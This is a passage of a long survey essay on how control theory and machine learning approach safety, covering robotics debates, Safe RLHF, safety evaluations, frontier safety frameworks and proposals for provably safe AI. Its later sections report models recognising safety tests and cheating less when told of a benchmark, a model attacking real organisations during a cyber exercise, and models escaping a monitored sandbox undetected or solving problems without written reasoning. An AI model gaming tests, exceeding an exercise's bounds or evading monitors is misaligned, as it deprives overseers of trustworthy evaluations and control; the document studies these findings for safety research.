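The CDC sessions average about 18 papers a year, at a conference that publishes more than a thousand. The organisers also searched a bibliographic database for paper titles containing the word "learning" at CDC, the American Control Conference and the European Control Conference. The share of such titles at these conferences rose between 2010 and 2025.

Publication counts show that control theorists now write much more about learning, or at least advertise it more. We can infer little from the counts about what they accept as evidence of safety. "Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control" (Wabersich and Zeilinger, CDC 2018) adds one to the count, but it contributes a certificate of the traditional kind.

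The word "learning" in a title is also an unreliable sign of a paper's subject. Control theorists have studied "iterative learning control", in which a machine improves at a repeated task by correcting its previous attempt, since the 1980s, and one paper in the 2016 sessions used the method for a team of quadrotors. A 2024 paper on approximating a predictive controller with a neural network does not have "learning" in its title. A growing share of titles with the word could come from newcomers who brought their own standards, from established control theorists who changed their minds, or from those who changed only their topic. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to read a sample of papers from each year and record how many had a theorem, how many had a hardware experiment, and how many trials each experiment included.

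The organisers' count of published code is a slightly better measure of habits, since code lets other researchers rerun an experiment. They found code for 38 of the 182 papers, or 20.9%. The true share is probably higher, because they looked for links in abstracts and for repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that referred to the paper, and may have missed code posted elsewhere.

The organisers' recommendations are better evidence of a change in attitude. They want shared benchmarks for learning-based control that measure safety and robustness as well as performance, and that record how much data and prior knowledge each method used. They still want guarantees for systems that learn while they operate. So these control theorists want machine learning's kind of evidence as well as their own. But they also chose the topic of the sessions, and the other CDC papers, more than 98% of the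 total, may reflect other views.

### Recht's complaint about both fields

Recht has published in both fields and is unhappy with the habits of each. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), a post for a graduate class, he describes AI researchers as people who "just do stuff" and fix bugs as they appear, expecting systems to become more robust as they become more capable. He says control theorists want students to learn advanced operator theory before they think about building anything, and believe that "the path to safety is always more math". A middle way, he says, has been harder to find than he would like.

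Both fields use optimal control, but Recht thinks that each draws the wrong philosophy from it. AI enthusiasts treat it as a universal recipe for decisions, in which one chooses the right cost function, updates the probabilities correctly, and minimises. Outside toy problems, nobody can carry out this recipe exactly. When a system also has to infer its state from noisy measurements, finding the best policy is at best PSPACE-complete, which means that computer scientists know of no efficient method for the general case, and at worst undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case. Designers therefore have to approximate, and then they cannot be sure which problem their program is solving.

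Control theorists often make the more modest claim that a cost function is a convenient design tool. An engineer can adjust the two matrices of a linear-quadratic regulator instead of several dozen separate gains. But Doyle showed that this design loses its guaranteed robustness once a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. Robust control can address this problem, but it is more difficult and requires more computation. Recht is not sure that Berkeley ever teaches it.

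The complexity results concern the worst case, so they do not show that any particular robot's problem is hard. They do undermine the claim that a learned policy must be good because its designers set out to optimise the right objective. Recht's descriptions of the two fields are caricatures. Control engineers flew the MH-96 without a stability proof, and Hoare and his colleagues spent decades trying to prove programs correct.

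### The first debates at ICRA

Roboticists come from both traditions, and since 2019 they have argued about them on stage at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). The organisers of the first debates, Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *The future of robotics research*, explain that they copied the idea from a workshop at ICML. Two speakers argued for a proposition and two against, and the audience voted before and after. About 400 people attended in 2019 and 1,100 in 2020, when the conference was online. Three of the propositions from 2019 and 2025 bear most directly on safety and learning:

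| Year | Proposition, in brief | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The spread of deep learning impedes scientific insight into robotics | Oliver Brock, Ryan Gariepy | Angela Schoellig, Nicholas Roy |
| 2019 | Robotics needs regulation and certification like aviation's, even if this slows innovation | James Mickens, Ludovic Righetti | Aude Billard, Melonee Wise |
| 2025 | Data will solve robotics and automation | Animesh Garg, Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake | Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling, Frank Park |

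Critics of deep learning in 2019 were opposing an already strong trend. In *The Pervasiveness of Deep Learning in Robotics Research*, a paper written for the debate, Jamieson (2019) reports that deep learning had become the largest category of papers at ICRA the year before. Jamieson also responds to the complaint that learned systems have no provable guarantees, arguing that nobody should assume the problem is insoluble. Jamieson's main example is work by Berkenkamp and colleagues, described as learning a neural-network policy while guaranteeing safety and stability. The example is weaker than this description suggests, because the experiment, on a simulated pendulum, did not use the error bound that the theorem requires.

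In a debate on certification reported in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2019), supporters argued that an unregulated market would not by itself minimise social harm. Opponents replied that robots and AI are inherently hard to certify because their behaviour can change over time and often depends on unpredictable people. Speakers also pointed out that a business can ignore a certification scheme if breaking the rules costs less than following them. According to the magazine, the panel broadly agreed that some form of regulation would eventually be necessary.

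The votes are poor evidence of what roboticists believed. Wang and colleagues report that opinion sometimes shifted markedly during a debate, even towards speakers who were arguing against their own convictions. The sides that speakers took also fit poorly with the idea of two camps. Schoellig, whose research combines learning with safety guarantees, defended deep learning. Billard opposed aviation-style certification in 2019 and the claim for data in 2025. Even if she was arguing against her own view on one of these occasions, the two positions are consistent, because a person can doubt both that learning is enough and that regulators could certify the result.

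Later debates returned to how researchers measure success. The proposition in a 2020 debate was that robotics relied too much on benchmark datasets and simulation. In 2021 the AI researcher Stuart Russell supported the motion that the field's measures of individual success create perverse incentives, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell in Robotics Debates* (2021).

Some people changed their minds between such events, usually because of a working system. Robohub reports that the roboticist John Leonard told a 2016 workshop on the limits of deep learning that he had been a sceptic until five months earlier, when he saw a system that steered a car directly from camera images. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* is by a roboticist who used to favour planning and modular methods. He credits his change of mind largely to cheap equipment that made it easy to record people performing tasks. Neither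 account mentions a new argument about safety.

### "Data will solve robotics"

ICRA's 2025 meeting in Atlanta ended with a debate in front of a packed auditorium. *Data will solve robotics and automation*, the *Science Robotics* version of the summary by Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), shows that by "data" the speakers meant large sets of demonstrations used to train generative models that control robots. They mainly debated whether such models would make robots capable, and safety was one argument among several.

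Accounts of the debate differ on Garg's position. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a blog post based on the video, presents his case for putting data first. He said that robotics had split into separate approaches and that data could give them a common foundation, but that researchers would have to do a lot of empirical work "before we can do science again". MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes him as recommending a hybrid of data and models. Both accounts can be right, because the organisers assigned the sides and the speakers gradually moved towards their own views.

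Tedrake, who argued for data, had earlier used sum-of-squares programming to prove that robot controllers were stable. He now works at the Toyota Research Institute, whose team ran the unusually careful trials of learned policies. In the debate he said that embracing data did not mean "know-nothingism", and that studying what the new systems could do would eventually lead to simple models that explained them. Rus and Tedrake also pointed out that engineers had built ships, engines and aeroplanes long before they understood the science. Engineers also used steam-engine governors long before Maxwell analysed their stability, which partly supports this argument, but some of those governors were unstable.

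Both sides used rare events to support their case. Park argued that a robot, such as a self-driving car, that copes with more than 99 per cent of situations can still cause a catastrophe in the rest. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", and said that safety-critical applications needed something deeper than learning by trial and error. By contrast, MIT CSAIL wrote in its account of Rus's research that recordings of real tasks capture rare but critical situations that model-based programming would miss.

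How far data can help depends on how rare the event is and how much data there is. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that the largest robot dataset so far contains about one year of recordings. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 hours, a year of representative data has a 58% chance of containing at least one example. If it arises once in a million hours, the chance is below 1%. A model can cover a situation without an example of it, but only if its designers thought of that situation.

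Goldberg, who moderated the debate, compares that one year with the text and images used to train large vision-language models, which a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view. At the current rate, he writes, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up. The figure depends heavily on the rate staying the same. If researchers collected one year of data in the first year and doubled that amount every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year.

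Goldberg expects general methods to win in the end. For now, he proposes combining them with "good old-fashioned engineering", made up of separate modules that people can understand, test and replace one at a time. Robots built this way can start work now and collect data while they work. His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. That is about 520 packages an hour. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, so if "a few" means three, they fail about 0.6% of the time. A warehouse can tolerate that rate because a person steps in and a dropped package rarely hurts anyone, but it would be too high for a robot that helps patients out of bed.

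One attendee thought that most of the audience leaned towards "false". An audience member asked about safety. According to *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, Goldberg referred to a demonstration in which a lightweight robot arm, controlled without any learning, shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor, and he jokingly suggested that the other side try it the following year. In that exchange, the case for the safety of model-based control rested on a demonstration. At 95% confidence, one successful shave rules out only failure rates above 95%. Haddadin presumably had stronger evidence that the arm was safe, such as an analysis of how hard it could press.

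## How safe reinforcement learning entered AI safety practice

Companies that build large language models employ teams to find out whether the models are dangerous. These teams mostly measure how the models behave, as reinforcement learning (RL) researchers do with simulated robots. Some of the people who established this practice had previously worked on safe RL.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

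In 2016, much of the public discussion of dangerous AI was about hypothetical superintelligent machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focused on accidents that researchers could already study, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designer did not intend. It described five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (side effects), or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). People may be too busy to check all of its work (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out mopping strategies (safe exploration), or use factory-floor chemicals in an office (distributional shift).

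"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems, and several of the remedies it lists come from control and robotics. A quadcopter far above the ground can experiment freely, because a person or another policy has time to rescue it. A learner with a model and a trusted policy may dive if the trusted policy can still pull out of the dive. In the terms of a safety filter, the states from which the quadcopter can recover are the safe set, and the trusted policy is the backup controller. Amodei and colleagues point out the similarity to H-infinity control, a branch of robust control that designs for the worst disturbance, and they cite reachability analysis several times. They also cite a paper by Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause on tuning robots under safety constraints.

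Amodei and colleagues did not adopt the control theorists' standard of evidence. For experiments, they proposed a set of toy environments with different traps that careless agents would fall into and clever ones could foresee. They discussed formal verification only briefly, under related work, where they praised the verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system but remarked that verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. They were equally doubtful about hand-written overrides. An engineer can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong when an agent runs a power grid. Proofs have the same difficulty, because someone has to write down what the system must avoid.

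According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), software safety engineering relies on a control structure that people programmed explicitly, which is another reason AI safety could not simply adopt existing methods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and finds aspects of them that such frameworks do not adequately address.

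### From simulated robots to chatbots

Dario Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI, where he, Alex Ray and Joshua Achiam released Safety Gym in 2019. It was close to the set of environments that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed in 2016. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and still runs it. Achiam, the first author of "Constrained Policy Optimization", stayed at OpenAI and became its head of mission alignment in 2024. These careers connect constrained RL with two leading AI companies, but they don't show that either company based its current tests on Safety Gym.

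The better-documented connection is through scalable oversight. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others trained agents from human judgements instead of a programmed reward. A person watched two short clips of an agent and chose the better one, and a neural network learned to predict these choices. After about 900 comparisons, the Hopper, a one-legged robot simulated in MuJoCo, could do a backflip. Mania, Guy and Recht later tried random search on the same robot, among others. AI companies now use the 2017 method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

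### Safe RLHF

In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is the response. If $R(y,x)$ is the score that a reward model gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-[R(y_1,x) - R(y_2,x)]}}.$$

A single score has to cover everything people care about. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so an annotator who must pick one winner has to decide privately how much each matters. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators also labelled each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and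 a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that $C$ tends to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below.

The link to safe RL is explicit here. The paper presents itself as the first to combine safe RL with RLHF, and it comes from the Peking University group that built Safety-Gymnasium. It starts from a hard constraint:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

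Dai and colleagues then observe that RL methods cannot easily guarantee this for every response, and replace it with a limit on the average,

$$\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. They solve this problem with the Lagrangian method, which here adjusts a price on harm.

The new constraint is even weaker than a budget of 25 violations per episode, because a very safe response has a negative cost, which can offset the cost of a harmful one. Costs in Safety Gym are never negative. If 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and the other 10% have a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies the constraint for any $d$ up to 0.8 even though one response in ten is harmful.

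Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before each of the last two rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training prompts. On their own evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating for helpfulness rose by 364 points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model. Its harmlessness rating rose by 238 points, or about 80% of comparisons.

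The team also trained models with seven fixed penalties on harm, as a designer without the Lagrangian method would. High penalties made the models more harmless but less helpful, and low penalties did the opposite. In a comparison judged by another language model, GPT-4, even the middle values did worse than the adjustable penalty.

Like other benchmark results, the 2.45% applies only to the prompts tested, and the experiment covered only single questions and answers. The training also pushed the language model towards responses that the cost model scored as safe, and those scores were sometimes wrong. In the last round, the cost model correctly classified about 86% of test responses as safe or harmful.

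Theorists have since tried to supply the missing guarantees, much as they did for safe RL on robots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and adds constraints that hold with high confidence. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two new algorithms converge to the best policy within the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses safe exploration. It guarantees with high probability that every policy run during training respects the harmlessness limits, including policies run only to collect feedback. But these papers still use constrained Markov decision processes, so their theorems limit an expected cost,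 and no theorem about that cost can show that it measures harm correctly.

Safe RLHF was an academic experiment and does not show that companies train their commercial models under a cost constraint. Some companies arrived at part of the idea independently. Meta, for example, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety for Llama 2, which it released three months before the Safe RLHF paper appeared.

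### Evaluations and thresholds

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) expresses the benchmark tradition directly: "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." The company uses fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployments, and audits where auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains this preference for measurement. The company does not assume that theory alone can predict future problems, so it also wants to learn from systems in real use.

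Evaluators distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. Capability evaluations test, for example, whether a model can break into a simulated computer network when told to. In behaviour evaluations, evaluators give the model an ordinary task and record whether it cheats, deceives or ignores a restriction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, does both. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

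A low score on a capability test is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. An evaluator who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, but a criminal who tries a thousand times is almost certain to see at least one. Better instructions or tools might also raise the success rate after the test.

AI companies use such scores in their safety frameworks to decide what safeguards a model needs. Each framework names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and states what safeguards the company must have in place before it trains or releases a model with them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Anthropic's original version required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and set the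 warning level to leave a sixfold margin in effective computing power before the dangerous capability. If a model fell just short of the warning level at one test, its effective computing power could therefore increase fourfold before the next test and still be within the margin.

The sixfold margin was a judgement, because no formula relates computing power to the ability to help a terrorist. A structural engineer who leaves a similar margin when designing a bridge can calculate what load it allows for.

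### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, made testing and safety margins part of a regulatory system. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires companies to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

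For each risk, the company must run state-of-the-art evaluations and define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the test, the test failed to bring out everything the model can do, or the safeguards do not work as intended. In most cases the company must also bring in independent evaluators.

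The evaluations belong to the benchmark tradition, but the rules around them are closer to safety engineering. Before release, a company has to explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Stating those conditions is like stating a theorem's assumptions, as control theorists do, although the explanation need not be a proof. The code does not say how large the margin must be, whereas aviation regulators set a numerical target.

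### Practices from other industries

Only some of these practices came from safe RL, and several are older than RL itself.

| Practice in AI companies | Where it was used earlier | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit during training | Constrained RL | Dai and colleagues adopt the formalism by name |
| Fixed test sets with scores | Machine learning benchmarks | The same field continued its own practice |
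| Safety levels that rise with the danger | Biological laboratories | Anthropic said in 2023 that it had modelled its levels on them |
| Teams that attack the system ("red teams") and hacking exercises | The military and computer security | Evaluators kept the names and many of the exercises |
| Several layers of safeguards ("defence in depth") | The military, nuclear power and computer security | OpenAI uses the term, but the route is unclear |
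| Safety margins | Structural engineering | Resemblance |
| Reports of serious incidents | Aviation and computer security | Resemblance |

Critics think the industry has borrowed too little. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that language models keep scoring higher on benchmarks but are still not guaranteed to perform reliably in the real world. He contrasts them with aeroplanes and nuclear technology, and proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. He also cites the engineer Mary Cummings, who points out that the US military developed drones for 30 years, whereas generative AI went to market without a comparable period of testing.

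Carchidi is right that a rising score is not a guarantee. But his standard is stricter than the one in aviation, where regulators certify flight software without proof that it cannot fail. He also wants the same input always to produce the same output. That would make tests easier to repeat, but the output could still be wrong every time.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only trained a more capable model.

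### Models that suspect a test

Brakes perform the same whether or not an engineer is measuring them, so a fair sample of tests is evidence of how they will perform in ordinary driving. Some systems behave differently when tested. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. Language models can also recognise tests, although nobody deliberately programmed them to.

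In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research that AISI published on 2 December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. In June, Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reported that the laboratory Neo Research had given the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for awareness of being evaluated. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

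A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act on that possibility. If it did, most test results would lose their value. By the rule of three, 300 runs without misbehaviour normally support a misbehaviour rate below 1%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs and always behaved well when it did, only the other 12 would be informative, and they would support only a rate below about 22%.

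So evaluators need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, which peralice picked because it seemed the most revealing.

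In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared tests with similar situations in real use and found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models behaving worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results if the information was correct and worsened them if it was false. This may explain peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The findings also mean that evaluators cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that models always look safer in tests than they are.

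Anthropic looks for signs of test awareness inside the model as well as in its written reasoning. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the company's tools linked such an internal sign to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to discount the audit.

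### The evaluators' response

A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

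Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. Following this advice does not make a good result more trustworthy.

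AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had restricted internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reviewed their design, and could resume most of its work. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, much as European regulators began to measure diesel emissions on the road. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement under which the research organisation's staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

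Evaluators also rely more on watching models in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI research behind the 96% figure, begins by acknowledging that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will behave as intended. Companies therefore often have a second language model read an agent's actions and reasoning, and block an action before it does harm. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the monitor is a learned system, with no proof that it will recognise a dangerous action.

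AISI also measured how often models got past such a monitor. Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

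Reading the model's reasoning would help the monitor, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this, without writing out any steps, on mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested could do so only on problems that would take the student about six minutes.

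## Whether advanced AI needs a proof of safety

AI companies test their models and monitor them in use, but they cannot yet show that a model will never do something catastrophic. Some researchers think developers of powerful systems should have to show this, or something close to it, before the systems are used. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the case in most detail. Its seventeen authors include specialists in formal verification and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, so part of the demand for proofs now comes from within machine learning.

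### The case against relying on tests

Aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices must meet strict safety standards. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems that are at least as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict, and that tests alone cannot show they do. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and testers would have almost no chance of finding it. A model might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. This worry has grown since 2024 because models now often suspect they are being tested.

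The paper's historical example is bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. The example supports theory more than proof, since structural engineers calculate loads and leave a safety margin without proving that a bridge cannot fall.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not insist on certainty either. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact as computing time grows. Three parts produce the guarantee, and each has a counterpart in the proof about the car that drives towards a wall:

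| Part | Task | Counterpart for the car | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what the system's outputs will do to the world | The equations of motion and the limit on braking | 0 to 5 |
| Safety specification | Defines which outcomes are acceptable | The distance to the wall never drops below zero | 0 to 7 |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | The barrier function and the check of its inequality | 0 to 10 |

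The scales rank methods by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is a level 1 world model, and a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited is level 3. For specifications, level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that an AI system interprets, while level 7 would cover everything people might want in every situation. Standard test sets are a level 2 verifier and automated attacks on the system are level 4, but Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the tester knows how much of the system's behaviour remains unexamined. The car's proof would score 10 as a verifier because a person can read it in a minute, but its specification would score only 3 because it covers a single limited property.

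The proposal also includes a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trusted backup that brings the system to a safe state. This design is close to the Simplex architecture. Developers could also approve a system for a limited time and verify it again afterwards, which shortens the period the proof has to cover.

### Proof-carrying code and control theory for alignment

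In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only proof can guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. They argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. A short, simple program can check a proof no matter who or what found it, so people could use proofs from an AI system they do not trust.

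Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI systems write proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware would not operate without such a proof. To stop a terrorist who wants to release a virus, for example, the chips that run the AI, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus would each require one. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Because Tegmark and Omohundro consider large neural networks too messy to prove much about, they want AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Their plan therefore depends on how much of the network's ability the code retains.

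Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, proposes using control theory itself for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from physical circuits up to society, and asks what people can measure and adjust at each. A toy example links training to behaviour:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t.$$

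Here $w_t$ represents the model's weights, $u_t$ the training update, $y_t$ a score such as toxicity, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ noise. A linear-quadratic regulator steers the weights towards a target $w^\star$, and Perrier suggests adding a Kalman filter to estimate what can't be measured directly.

Doyle showed that a controller built from that combination has no guaranteed margins. The example also assumes that toxicity depends on the weights in a known, linear way, and that the designer already knows which weights $w^\star$ would be safe. Finding such weights is most of the alignment problem. Perrier's more practical suggestion is to aim for limits that hold with high probability, instead of absolute guarantees, for systems as random as language models.

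### A conversation as a control problem

The roboticists Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac worked out a closer analogy in *Human-AI Safety*. They treat a conversation as a game of the kind used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The state $z$ is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation, and its actions are the things it says. The user takes the place of the wind. People's preferences go into the objective, while critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, become hard constraints. If $\ell(z)$ measures the distance from failure, the value of a conversation that starts at $z_0$ is

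$$V(z_0) = \max_{\text{AI}} \; \min_{\text{user}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(z_t).$$

When $V$ is zero or positive, the AI system can keep the user safe as long as the user's behaviour stays within the range the designer considers possible. A wide range makes the system overcautious, and a narrow one leaves reckless users without a guarantee of safety.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a safety filter can keep such a conversation out of the failure set forever if its monitor correctly predicts whether a cautious fallback policy would still work after each proposed reply. The theorem also defines failure by what the AI system perceives, so a chatbot that distresses somebody without noticing has not failed by that definition. By Kim's standard for barrier functions, such a filter remains a candidate until somebody verifies the monitor.

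Most guardrails for language models block bad outputs, but a car heading for an obstacle needs a better command to replace the bad one. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate the safety value and propose safe actions. ReGuard read a text description of a simulated road and chose whether to steer left, right or straight on.

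| Who steered | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on the exact filter's labels, one action at a time | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's verdicts, one action at a time | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

GPT-5 had no training on this task and hardly any time to think, so its score is little evidence about control theory. The two models that learned one action at a time are more informative. They differed mainly in who judged their actions, and the one given accurate verdicts steered slightly better than ReGuard. Much of ReGuard's advantage therefore came from learning from real consequences, in this case simulated crashes. Foresight mattered more when the guardrail only corrected another driver. A monitor trained to predict an immediate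 crash warned too late for even a good recovery policy to help.

ReGuard's own monitor did not meet the theorem's condition. It detected only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's recovery policy would fail.

The other experiments were less conclusive. In an online shop, ReGuard kept the basket under a $50 budget from seven of eight starting points, as did GPT-4o, which had no special training. Seven out of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to 99.7%. ReGuard also advised a simulated human driver, who reached the goal in 64.2% of runs with advice and 44.9% without. But the researchers had told ReGuard the correct action, so this tested only whether it could persuade the driver to take it.

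Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fixed specification and a simulator that reliably detects harm. No such simulator exists for a conversation with a suicidal teenager, so other researchers work with the text itself. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat harmful responses as the failure set and estimate from a model's hidden state whether a half-finished answer will become harmful. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses barrier functions to push the hidden state towards a region that a classifier has learned to label safe.

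The *BarrierSteer* paper states that its method offers no worst-case guarantee. The classifier learns from a finite number of examples, but the number of possible answers is enormous, and a hidden state that looks safe can still turn into unsafe text in the later stages of the network. Without an invariant set, guarantees also weaken as a conversation goes on. If each answer has at least a 95% chance of being safe, whatever came before, the guaranteed chance that all of them are safe is about 90% for two answers and 60% for ten. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) reports that multiplying its single-turn bounds in this way certifies at most two turns at the 90% level.

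### Modelling people and society

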